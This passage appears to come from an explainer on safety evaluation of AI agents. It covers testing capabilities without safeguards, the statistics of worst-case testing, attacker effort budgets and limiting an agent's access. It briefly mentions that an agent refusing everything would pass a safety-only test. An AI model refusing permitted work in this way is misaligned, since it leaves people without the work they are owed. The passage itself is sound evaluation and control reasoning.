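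Sol's failure counts in favour of releasing it in a way that the clumsy agent's low score did not. If a model can't cause a particular kind of harm even without safeguards and with skilled people trying to help, its inclinations matter little for that harm. This conclusion holds only until someone builds a better harness or finds a better method. Astra's safety depends on its safeguards and its behaviour, so testers have to examine both.

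A worst-case standard also requires far more testing than an average does. If an agent causes no harm in five runs of a scenario, its true rate of harm in that scenario could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without harm. Testers can apply the standard only to scenarios they have thought of, so an agent that passes may still do worse in one they missed.

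An agent that refuses everything would pass any standard that tests only safety, so evaluators also have to require a minimum amount of useful work. They must also decide how much effort an attacker may spend. Some agents might pass if the attacker is limited to 10 attempts, but all of them might fail if the limit is 100. If they all fail, a company that still has to buy one would need a ranking to choose the least risky, and could limit what that agent can access.
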